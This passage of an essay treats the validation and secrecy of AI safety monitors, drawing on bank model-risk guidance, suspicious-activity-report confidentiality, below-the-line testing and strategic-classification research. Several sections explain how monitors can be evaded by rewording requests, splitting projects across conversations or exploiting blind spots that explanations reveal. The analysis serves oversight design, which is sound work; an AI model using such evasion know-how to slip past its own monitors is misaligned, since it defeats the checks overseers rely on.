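The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other passages that the agencies dropped, including those on verifying code, analyzing overrides and testing old and new versions side by side. Two of these checks might have caught JPMorgan's mistake. Banks can still run both, but the guidance no longer includes them.

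A bank that ignores SR 26-2 will not receive supervisory criticism for that alone, but the agencies say in a footnote that they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. How much this changes depends on how binding the old guidance, SR 11-7, was. According to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. The article argues that examiners will keep asking banks about their models whatever the new guidance's legal status.

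SR 26-2 covers other kinds of AI but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. They expect banks to rely on their general risk management for both. If a bank ran a safety monitor on its own chatbot, the guidance would cover a small classifier that gives only a score, but not a language model that reasons through a case and writes its verdict. This is odd because the language model is harder to validate.

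At the same time, the Federal Reserve also withdrew SR 21-8, a 2021 joint statement on model risk management for banks' anti-money-laundering systems. These are the bank systems most like safety monitors, since they search huge numbers of ordinary transactions for rare crimes. Orrick notes that the statement had clarified how to categorize these systems, when testing was duplicative and how much flexibility banks had to update them quickly. It adds that the agencies did not replace the statement with anything specific. Systems that meet the new definition of a model now come under SR 26-2. A system that only flags every cash deposit above a fixed amount probably doesn't qualify, because the definition excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them.

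The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The request does not appear to have come out by early December, more than seven months later. In June, however, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had already begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations.

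### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order from this fall, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what the government used to call artificial intelligence, so the term also covers ordinary systems such as a customer service chatbot. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

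The OCC's framework is not binding on banks. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, and examiners aren't supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank could still learn a good deal from the framework about what an examiner may ask.

The OCC's framework has sixteen components and an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The main principle is that controls can become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. An examiner can consider what would happen if the system failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, all of which matter more than how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a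 sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and whether anyone can explain it.

By this reasoning, a monitor that can delete an account deserves more scrutiny than one that only adds a case to a queue. A fallback, which passes a question to a weaker model, would rank below an outright block because it is easy to reverse and affects most users only slightly. The company could reasonably owe less explanation for it.

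The components on documentation and auditability, and on internal audit and independent challenge, come under the heading "assurance", which the OCC defines as evidence that controls continue to work. Such records are for a reviewer who wants to test the system later and would be of no use to a person whose payment the bank stopped.

Two other parts of the framework suit safety monitors better than the 2011 text did. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring of a model may address rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. This matters for safety monitors because a good average can hide their worst misses. Banks may also adapt the frequency and independence of their reviews to systems that change continuously or give different answers to the same input. A yearly review would be of little use for a monitor that its developer retrains every month.

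### Validating a safety monitor

A validator of a safety monitor would first check what input the monitor receives. If it processes one conversation at a time, it cannot detect a dangerous project split into harmless-looking questions across twenty conversations. Tests on single conversations would never reveal this, so the validator would assess conceptual soundness before measuring error rates. The validator would also ask where the training examples came from and whether they resemble what real attackers write, and would translate or reword the same harmful request to see how easily the verdict changes.

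In the 2011 text, the agencies also accepted that a bank might adjust a model to be conservative. They wanted the bank to define and measure the adjustment, and warned that too much conservatism leads people to discount the results. Anthropic's safety margin in biology, the band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks anyway, is such an adjustment. To justify it, the company would have to show a validator how many harmful and harmless requests the margin blocks.

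Ongoing monitoring needs more changes. The agencies treated frequent overrides as a sign of a bad model, but even a good monitor for rare harms will be overridden often. In the earlier example, reviewers who judged every case correctly would overturn about 98% of the flags, even though the monitor catches 99% of harmful requests. The validator should compare the share of flags overturned with the share expected given the monitor's error rates and the rarity of harm. A sudden rise in the share overturned would still be worth investigating.

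Finding misses among the requests the monitor passed is just as difficult. The 2011 text suggests comparing a fast model with a slower and more accurate one, and an AI company could have a stronger monitor recheck a random sample. But in the example, only one of about 994,900 passed requests is harmful, so a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including it.

Outcomes are also harder to observe than in lending. A bank eventually finds out which borrowers repaid, but an AI company that blocks a request doesn't learn what the person would have done with the answer. If it lets a harmful request through, the harm may happen months later, with nothing to connect it to the conversation. Monitors of agents are easier to check because actions such as deleting a file leave evidence. For other monitors, the validator mostly has to use test cases whose correct verdict is known in advance.

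If the validator runs 300 independent harmful test cases and the monitor catches all of them, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. A monitor with miss rate *m* catches all 300 with probability (1 − *m*)^300, which is about 4.9% when *m* is 1%. The validator can therefore rule out miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Bringing that limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a miss. At a miss rate of 1%, a monitor that faced 100,000 harmful requests would let 1,000 through.

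The cases need to be independent. If the 300 cases are 10 attacks with 30 rewordings each, and the monitor treats all rewordings of an attack alike, the validator effectively has 10 cases. Ten cases without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 26%.

The 1% limit also applies only to cases like the ones tested. Attackers look for requests that a monitor misses, whereas borrowers don't usually search for applications that a scorecard misjudges. If attackers find a method that wasn't in the test set, the monitor could miss it every time, and the perfect score on the 300 cases would still be accurate. A validation report should therefore describe the kinds of attack tested as well as the miss rate. Publishing that description would be risky, because it would also show attackers what hasn't been tested.

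Companies that build products on another firm's AI model depend on a monitor they can't inspect. Banks have the same problem with models they buy. The 2011 advice was to get test results and known limitations from the vendor, vary the inputs, and track the model's performance on the bank's own cases. A hospital using a commercial AI model could do much of this by running a few hundred ordinary clinical questions every month and counting how many the monitor blocks. The hospital would learn little about what the monitor misses, but misses are mainly the AI company's responsibility.

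### Reusing bank examination for AI

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can use tools they already have to check that banks' AI systems operate safely. His argument is somewhat persuasive for AI companies too, because an outside examiner can study a confidential system, ask for changes and check later whether the company made them, without the company having to reveal anything to attackers.

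Some practical material for examining banks' AI already exists. In September, an umbrella group of state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many examiners may soon have experience using these materials.

The main objection to examining models is that it produces paperwork. Orrick writes that SR 11-7 led banks to invest heavily in validation cycles, documentation and organizational structures. Industry feedback and the OCC's comments suggested that examiners and banks had applied the guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require these banks to validate their models every year. The London Whale case also supports the objection, since JPMorgan formally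 reviewed its new model and approved it.

But a weak review is as much a reason to strengthen the reviewer as to cut the paperwork. American Banker accepts that a framework built for predictable statistical models suited large language models poorly and slowed their adoption, but argues that the danger lies in removing it without a replacement. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that growing risks from AI have led the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee to urge regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks.

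Rules for safety monitors could sensibly keep the parts of SR 11-7 that help someone repeat a test or get a monitor changed. These include the test cases and their results, a record of each version, and a list of reviewers' objections and what the company did about them. A long description of the monitor's architecture is less useful, especially if the company replaces the monitor a few months later.

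AI companies also differ from banks in who is harmed by a bad model. The 2026 text defines model risk as adverse financial consequences, and a bank that lends on a faulty scorecard loses its own money, so it has a reason to want honest validation even if nobody examines it. When an AI company's monitor misses a request for help with a pathogen, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Some AI companies have let outside evaluators work inside the company, but these evaluators don't have a bank examiner's legal powers. An AI company therefore has less reason than a bank to look for its monitor's misses, and less outside pressure to do so.

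## How banks record and keep secret a suspicion of money laundering

When a bank misses a money launderer, most of the harm also falls on outsiders, such as the victims of the crime that produced the money, and the bank may even earn fees from the account. Congress therefore requires banks, under the Bank Secrecy Act (enacted in 1970), to look for suspicious transactions and report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

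The bank must explain its suspicion fully in the suspicious activity report (SAR), but it does not have to give the customer an explanation and may not tell him that the report exists.

### From alert to report

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, divides the handling of suspicious activity into five stages: raising an alert, managing it, deciding whether to report, filing the report, and watching for further activity.

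Suppose a customer deposits $9,500 in cash on four days within two weeks. Banks must file a routine report on anyone whose cash deposits or withdrawals exceed $10,000 in a day, and some people split larger sums to stay under that limit, which is called structuring and is illegal in itself. Banks can use a filter that looks for repeated cash deposits between, say, $7,000 and $10,000, and these deposits would trigger an alert.

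An analyst then compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the customer. If he owns a busy restaurant, $9,500 may be an ordinary day's takings, and the analyst can close the alert. If he told the bank he was a student with a part-time job, the analyst opens a case. An investigator may look at his other accounts and ask him where the cash came from.

eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the text of the federal rule, requires a SAR if the transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that

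- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide that it does;
- the customer designed the transactions to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements; or
- the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

Under the third condition, a good explanation from the customer can prevent a report, so he may get a chance to clear himself before the bank decides. The investigator can't tell him, however, that the bank is considering a report. According to the manual, a bank must also report suspected crimes by its own insiders, whatever the amount, and crimes involving $25,000 or more, even if it has no suspect.

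The bank has 30 days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect at that point, it can take another 30 days to identify one. For urgent matters, such as ongoing laundering, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

The most important part of a SAR is the narrative, in which the bank describes what happened in its own words. Under a 2009 version of the FFIEC procedures, examiners were to sample a bank's SARs and check that the narratives were complete and clearly explained why the activity was suspicious. The bank would need to describe the four deposits, the customer's stated income and what he said when the investigator asked about the cash, rather than just write "several large cash deposits". If a grand jury subpoena first drew the bank's attention to him, law enforcement discourages the bank from mentioning the subpoena in the narrative,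 because grand jury proceedings are secret too.

The bank must keep the SAR and its supporting documents for five years after filing, and give the documents to law enforcement or its regulators on request. These authorities can therefore check the bank's explanation against the evidence.

### Why the customer may not know

The ban covers the SAR and any information that would reveal it exists. Even if a court subpoenas the report in a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse to produce it and must tell FinCEN about the request. The law also protects the bank from being sued by the customer for filing the report or keeping it secret.

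FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the federal banking agencies on September 2, gives three reasons for keeping these reports secret. Disclosure could damage investigations by alerting suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file the reports.

Only guilty customers could use a warning to move their money or destroy evidence, but the bank usually doesn't know who is guilty. It also couldn't tell customers about their SARs after they turn out to be innocent, because if banks did this routinely, other customers could learn something from not being told.

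The secrecy is narrower than many banks have assumed, because it does not cover the facts, transactions and documents behind a SAR. A bank can tell the student that it is worried about four cash deposits, give their dates and amounts, and say that it may close his account because of suspected illegal activity. It can't tell him that it reported him. A customer who knows the rules may well guess that it did, but according to the joint statement, disclosing the underlying facts alone does not count as revealing a SAR, even if someone could deduce from them that a SAR exists.

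An AI company could similarly tell a user which request its monitor blocked without disclosing whether it had also referred the account to investigators. But the facts can still help an offender. If the bank mentions the four deposits, a launderer learns which pattern it noticed.

### Searching just below the threshold

A bank's filters can also miss suspicious activity, which leaves no alert for an analyst to review. The standard way to look for these misses is below-the-line testing. *AML Model Validation Requirements*, by the compliance software vendor Sphinx, describes how a bank lowers an alert threshold, runs past transactions through the looser filter, and reviews a sample of the additional alerts.

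Suppose a filter flags any customer who deposits $30,000 in cash within 15 days. A tester lowers the threshold to $20,000 and reruns the filter on last year's transactions, which produces 2,000 more alerts. Reviewers examine a random 200 of them and judge six, or 3%, to be suspicious. That suggests the bank missed about 60 suspicious cases. Because the sample contained only six suspicious alerts, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%, or about 20 to 130 cases. The bank then has to decide whether finding them is worth the work of reviewing 2,000 more alerts a year.

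A bank can also test a higher threshold by reviewing a large sample of the alerts it would eliminate. If none of them look suspicious, the bank can probably raise the threshold and save the time spent on those alerts.

Sardine, which sells fraud-detection software, cautions that a clean sample is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that the threshold is sound, and that banks have to repeat the test as criminals' behavior changes. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* notes that rule-based systems can't adjust their own thresholds, so people have to review them regularly.

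The main weakness is that testers find only misses close to the line. The 2,000 alerts would not include a launderer who deposits $5,000 a month or one who uses a method that no filter covers. The reviewers' judgment is also uncertain, because they decide whether a case looks suspicious and seldom learn whether anyone committed a crime.

Still, this is a better way to look for a safety monitor's misses than sampling at random, which had about a 1% chance of finding the one missed request in the earlier example. Reviewing the 10,000 passed requests with the highest scores would probably find that request if its score was just short of a flag, but would miss it if an attacker had disguised it well enough to get a very low score.

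### What the reports cost and achieve

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2023, by its own count. Estimates of the work behind each one differ by a factor of more than ten. FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours per SAR. *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, from the securities industry association SIFMA, cites a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, which found that banks spend 21.41 hours for every SAR they file.

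If those figures applied to all 4.6 million reports, the total would be about 98 million hours a year by the banks' estimate and 9 million by FinCEN's, equivalent to roughly 47,000 and 4,400 full-time workers. The banks want lighter rules, so they have a reason to prefer a high number. But a low number may leave out work the system requires, such as investigating alerts that don't lead to a report.

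The 19 banks in a 2018 Bank Policy Institute study reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of SARs.

That 4% understates how much the reports are used, because an investigator can search FinCEN's database for a suspect's name without contacting the bank. In a 2020 audit, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. That figure is the share who used any of these reports, including routine cash reports, so most SARs could still go unread. Neither study can show how many crimes the reports prevented or solved.

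The GAO also examined costs at 11 banks. Complying with the act accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

Banks file some reports mainly to protect themselves, a practice called defensive filing. A bank that fails to report a real launderer risks a penalty, whereas an unnecessary report takes only staff time. Suppose a report costs $1,000 to prepare, and the bank sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 million penalty if it doesn't file. The expected penalty is $5,000, so the bank files, even if it thinks the report will be useless to the police. Penalties can be much larger than $5 million. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

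The law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes how banks often reported restaurants and other small businesses for structuring when the businesses had ordinary reasons for making several cash deposits, because the banks believed that examiners expected it. Banks also felt they were expected to drop customers with many SARs, so some of these businesses may have lost their accounts over time. A report that a bank files just to be safe can therefore hurt an innocent customer, who can't dispute it because he doesn't know about it.

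### Decisions not to report

Banks also used to write long explanations of why they had not filed a SAR. FinCEN encouraged this in 2006 but did not require it. In its examination procedures, the FFIEC told examiners to check whether a bank had a process for documenting these decisions. WilmerHale reports that regulators' enforcement lawyers sometimes second-guessed decisions that a bank hadn't exhaustively justified.

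On October 9, 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the federal banking agencies published answers to four common questions. They wrote that, under the act, banks are neither required nor expected to document a decision not to file a SAR. If a bank does so anyway, a short statement will usually be enough, although the bank may want to write more about a complex investigation. Banks also need not conduct a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued. The answers did not change the law, and the examiners' manual now opens with a notice that refers examiners to them.

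Three weeks earlier, John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial intelligence, had made the case for the change in a speech to compliance specialists (Hurley 2025, *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*). He said, "Every hour spent documenting a non-SAR is an hour not spent protecting Americans," and argued that examiners should judge how well a bank's whole program finds and reports suspicious activity, not whether it filed a particular SAR.

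A bank that files one SAR for every 25 alerts dismisses 24 alerts per report. If it spent 15 minutes documenting each dismissal, the documentation would take six hours per SAR, three times FinCEN's estimate for the report itself.

However, Hurley's own plan for judging banks requires a way to check dismissed alerts. He wants to measure how often a bank misses activity it should have caught, and some of those misses are alerts that an analyst wrongly closed. If the analyst wrote "owns a restaurant, deposits match sales", a reviewer can check this in a few minutes. Without a note, the reviewer has to repeat the investigation and can't tell a reasonable judgment from a careless one. Reviewers could also use the notes to find an analyst or a badly designed filter that keeps causing the same mistake.

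A one-sentence reason for each dismissal would preserve most of this benefit and take much less work than the files banks used to compile. WilmerHale, which welcomes the change, expects many banks to keep some documentation for quality control. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, advises banks to keep certain practices until examiners clearly change their behavior. If examiners still want to see the notes, banks will keep writing them regardless of FinCEN's answer.

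For a safety monitor, the equivalent record would cover flags a human reviewer cleared. Recording a reason for every request the monitor passed would be pointless, since almost none of them raised any suspicion.

### The 2026 proposal

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader reform of the anti-money-laundering programs that banks and other financial institutions must have. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), these institutions would have to assess their risks and give more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. If a bank had set up its program properly, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only for a significant or systemic failure in running it. FinCEN would also consider whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the program's effectiveness.

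Banks would still need independent testing, but auditors should not substitute their subjective judgment for the bank's. This may stop auditors from demanding paperwork out of habit. It could also weaken effective challenge, because when a reviewer thinks a threshold is too high, the bank can often call that judgment subjective. FinCEN added that it shares the industry's concerns about applying model risk management to these programs, and ten days later the Federal Reserve withdrew its statement on that subject.

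The proposal is not yet in force, though comments closed on June 9. The accounting firm BDO (2026) reported in August that FinCEN had announced no target date for a final rule, and that institutions would have about 12 months to comply once it came out. The Federal Reserve's own version, published in July, left out a requirement that regulators give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action against a bank. Morrison Foerster described both versions as proposals on October 26, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

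Some critics want the reform to go further. Anthony, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Treasury should at least raise the reporting thresholds to account for inflation. Fixed thresholds cover more ordinary transactions as prices rise, so banks have to examine and report more of them even if crime stays the same.

On December 3, Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* on a review by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, and two other international bodies. The review concluded that the United States is falling short in fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. Supporters of the proposal can take the review as evidence that the present system produces too much paperwork and too few results, but it also makes lighter enforcement harder to defend.

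### Accounts closed without a reason

Secrecy hurts a customer most when the bank closes his account. He may be unable to receive his wages or pay rent, and he has little recourse if he doesn't know what worried the bank. If he lost a checking account, the notice duty in the credit rules described earlier doesn't help him, because it covers only credit.

Closures have also become a political issue. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", which directed regulators to review banks for "politicized debanking" and penalize them where warranted. The joint statement cites two final rules from 2026 that bar several regulators from pushing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views. The rules also cover lawful but politically disfavored businesses, if the only reason for the pressure is a perceived risk to the bank's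 reputation.

Secrecy makes accusations of political debanking hard to check. Suppose a bank closes the account of an activist who deposits a lot of cash from fundraising events. If it gives no reason, neither he nor the public can tell whether it objected to the cash or to his politics, and the bank can't easily clear its name.

The September 2026 statement was partly a response to the order. Banks had asked what they could tell customers during fraud investigations, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN clarifies that banks may discuss fraud and account closures* (2026) describes the statement as an attempt to clear up confusion. Banks may tell a customer that suspected fraud could be the reason for a frozen payment, a rejected deposit or a closed account, and may discuss what the customer can do about it.

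The statement does not require banks to do any of this. But the law firm Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* (2026) warns that banks can no longer cite SAR secrecy as a reason for saying nothing, and may find silence harder to defend to an examiner or in court. Pratt's *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* (2026) argues that regulators should make explanations mandatory.

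The UK's Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025 cover many accounts with contracts made from April 28, 2026. A bank that closes such an account must generally give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a reason specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. It can act faster if it reasonably suspects serious crime, and it doesn't have to give a reason if doing so would be unlawful. British law also makes it an offense to tip off a customer about a report of suspected money laundering.

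These exceptions can reveal the bank's suspicion. If most customers get 90 days' notice and a specific reason, someone who gets neither can guess that the bank suspects him of a crime. American banks avoid this only because they so often give other customers no reason either. A missing explanation reveals more when more customers receive one, which is a good argument for giving suspects a true but limited reason instead of silence.

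### When a loan refusal rests on a suspicion

A refused borrower has a right to the principal reasons, so a lender that has also filed a SAR about the borrower must explain the refusal without revealing the report. Suppose a woman applies for a $20,000 car loan, and her employer tells the bank that her pay slips are not genuine. The bank refuses the loan and files a SAR. The joint statement doesn't discuss credit notices, but it distinguishes between a report and the facts behind it, which suggests that the bank could cite the problem with the pay slips without mentioning the SAR.

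| Reason on the notice | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "We filed a suspicious activity report about you" | Illegal, because it reveals the SAR |
| "You did not meet our internal standards" | Not specific enough for Regulation B |
| "Insufficient length of employment" | Inaccurate, if that was not the reason |
| "Your employer did not confirm the pay slips you sent" | Acceptable under both rules, if true |

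The last reason works because the bank refused her the loan over the pay slips, and would have done so even if there were no system for reporting SARs. She also learns what to correct if her employer made a mistake.

A milder phrase such as "unable to verify income" might be accurate if the bank couldn't reach the employer. It is harder to justify if the bank has concluded that the applicant forged the documents, because a lender isn't allowed to pick the closest reason on a checklist when the real one isn't listed.

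The two duties do conflict if the bank automatically refuses anyone on whom it has filed a SAR in the past two years. The SAR is then the principal reason for the refusal, and the bank can't lawfully disclose it. The notice would be incomplete without it, and false if the bank gave another reason instead. The safest solution is to have a loan officer review the facts behind the old report and refuse the loan only if those facts justify it. This would also protect customers from the effects of defensive filing, because a restaurant owner whom the bank once reported just to be safe would get a fresh decision based on his deposits.

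## When giving reasons helps people evade a monitor

Banks keep suspicious activity reports secret because a warning could help a guilty customer. How much it would help depends on what he can change, how hard the change is, and whether he is any less dangerous afterward. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification.

### Rules that people can see

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school could use the number of books at home to choose its students, until parents learn of the rule and buy books that nobody reads.

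"Strategic Classification" models classification as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each applicant. Contestant, who knows the rule, can change his features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and picks the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 2 more to him than rejection, so if his original features would be rejected, he will change them whenever he can get accepted at a cost below 2. Jury wants its decision to match the correct classification of his original features.

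Suppose children do well if their homes already have at least 50 books, and any family will buy up to 20 more to get a place. If the school asks for 50 books, every family with 30 or more gets in. If it asks for 70, only families that started with at least 50 get in. The school then judges everyone correctly even though its rule is public, but families with 50 to 69 books have to buy some they don't need. Similarly, a safety monitor could use a stricter threshold, but more harmless users would have to rework their requests. This fits Anthropic's warning that visible safeguards would mean more false positives.

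The main theorem covers costs that Hardt and colleagues call separable, which take the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

This cost is an amount that depends on where Contestant ends up minus an amount that depends on where he started, as with the books. For such costs, Jury can efficiently use labeled examples to learn a rule whose accuracy is as close as it likes to the best possible. For costs in general, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large populations. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption, even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable.

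Even the best possible accuracy may be poor. If people can change their features without effort, everyone can match whatever Jury accepts, so Jury can only accept everyone or reject everyone. This is a serious problem for a monitor that reacts mainly to wording, because rewording a request takes almost no effort.

Some changes are expensive even for people who write their own messages. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam, and based the cost of each change on how much revenue the spammer would lose by making it. A spammer can lengthen a message at almost no cost, but removing the link defeats the message's purpose. In simulations with even a small amount of gaming, their classifier outperformed a standard one, even when the costs they gave it were partly wrong. However, real spammers may find changes that the researchers didn't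 model.

The theory suggests building monitors to check for whatever an attacker can't do without. An attacker can phrase a request for dangerous instructions in many ways, but the answer is useful to him only if it contains the instructions. A monitor that checks answers should therefore be harder to evade than one that checks only requests, and giving reasons for its decisions should also be safer.

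### Improvement and disguise

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) point out in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that some of the effort people make is what the evaluator wants, whereas Hardt and colleagues treat every change as a way to fool the rule.

In their main example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 10 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 10 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 6 to both. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating. If both count equally, an hour of cheating or copying raises the final grade by 5 points and an hour of studying raises it by 6, so the student studies.

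But if studying added only 4 points to each score, no weighting would work, because half an hour of cheating and half an hour of copying would add 5 to each. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a simple weighted sum of the scores is enough to make people choose the desired activity whenever they can't do better by shifting their effort to something else.

*The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) similarly defines gaming as changing an estimate without changing the quality being estimated. Someone whose insurer tracks his steps is gaming if he straps the tracker to his dog, but not if he takes up exercise. Borrowers are harder to classify. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when people who hope to buy a home start using credit cards and paying them off just to build a credit history, because this doesn't make them more responsible. But *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone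 and Strandburg, 2019) argues that a borrower who pays her debts on time to raise her score probably does become a better risk.

Lenders can't count on applicants to improve, though. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the threshold prefer manipulation to improvement because it takes less effort, even though it is less certain to work. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model in which repeated dealings help. Improvement carries over to later rounds but gaming doesn't, so the evaluator can encourage a wider range of good behavior.

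People facing a safety monitor have no equivalent of studying. A poisoner can only disguise his request or give up, and disguising it leaves him as dangerous as before, whatever weights the monitor uses. A few people may abandon a plan once they know that a monitor has detected it, but they would also learn that from a block without a reason.

The toxicologist who rewords her request was harmless to begin with, so she doesn't improve either. Her case is closer to what Cofone and Strandburg call error correction, in which a person gets the right decision by changing her behavior to get around a rule that was wrong about her. The main direct benefit of explaining a monitor's verdict is that harmless people can correct its errors, but harmful people can also use the explanation to cause new ones, which is the main risk.

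### The legal argument over secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg think organizations exaggerate the danger of gaming. To game a rule, a person has to know which features count and something about how they combine. She also has to be able to change those features and gain more than she loses by doing so. Suppose the police suspect anyone who buys a plane ticket in cash on the day of travel. A drug smuggler could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but if he uses cash to avoid leaving a trail, switching to a card makes his business riskier.

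They recommend partial disclosure, such as publishing the factors in a credit decision but not the weights. They also warn that organizations may prefer secrecy because it can hide bias and careless design. Hiding a weak rule may be easier than improving it. AI companies have the same temptation, since a monitor that mostly reacts to alarming words is embarrassing as well as easy to evade.

Their reassurance depends on two conditions that mostly don't hold for safety monitors. They assume that people can rarely falsify the data a rule uses, because it tends to come from third parties such as credit bureaus, but a user of an AI model writes the whole request herself. They also set aside deep learning systems that process raw data, on the grounds that organizations rarely used these to make decisions about individuals. A monitor that reads text is such a system, and it has no short list of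 factors to publish.

Bambauer and Zarsky are more neutral. They say a designer can respond to gaming by hiding the rule, making it more complex, changing it often, or basing it on things that people can't easily change. Their best example comes from highway policing, where one set of guidelines listed a single key on the ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener as possible signs of a drug courier. Couriers who learn this can add keys and clean the car. The police can't respond by keeping their reasons secret, because the law requires them to document the grounds for every arrest and most searches. But they can use dogs, because large quantities of some drugs smell no matter what the courier does.

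American law therefore already requires explanations in a field with many adversaries. But a police officer explains a search after carrying it out, and a drug courier can't try again a few seconds later with the same drugs, as a blocked user can with the same request.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, accept that tax authorities may have to hide which signs of fraud they look for, and ask how outsiders could check a secret rule. One method is a cryptographic commitment. To make one, an AI company would compute a short code from its monitor and publish the code before using the monitor. The code wouldn't reveal how the monitor worked, but if a court later ordered the company to hand over the monitor, the court could use the code to confirm that nobody had swapped in a different version.

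The company could add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could then prove that the sealed monitor produced the verdict a user received on a particular request, without publishing the monitor.

These methods show only that the company applied one rule consistently. A monitor that blocked every nurse would pass the test, and a nurse would still not know why it had blocked her. Kroll and colleagues say that a consistent rule can be a bad one, and that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, which may well include large AI models. Commitments would be most useful to an outside reviewer, who could check that the monitor he tested was the one the company had been running.

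### A safeguard without a key

A security engineer might reject the case for secrecy and argue that a monitor is already broken if a one-sentence reason is enough to defeat it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and engineers have since applied the principle widely. Secrets leak, and Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often learn about a classifier just from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders who know how the system works.

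A cipher keeps its secret in a key that the owner can replace in seconds, but a trained classifier has no such key. What it has learned is spread across millions of numbers or more, and in practice nobody can prove that it has no blind spots. If attackers find one, the company has to retrain the monitor, and the new version may have much the same blind spot if it learns from similar examples. The company could switch unpredictably among several monitors, which would act a little like a changing key. But the same harmless request might then pass one day and fail the next, and the reason given for one decision would be a poor guide to later ones.

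The reply seems right about current monitors, but it mainly justifies temporary secrecy. A company can reasonably withhold the details of a weakness while fixing it. If it is still withholding them a year later, attackers have probably found the weakness, and the people who still don't know about it are mostly harmless users and reviewers.

### What many explanations reveal together

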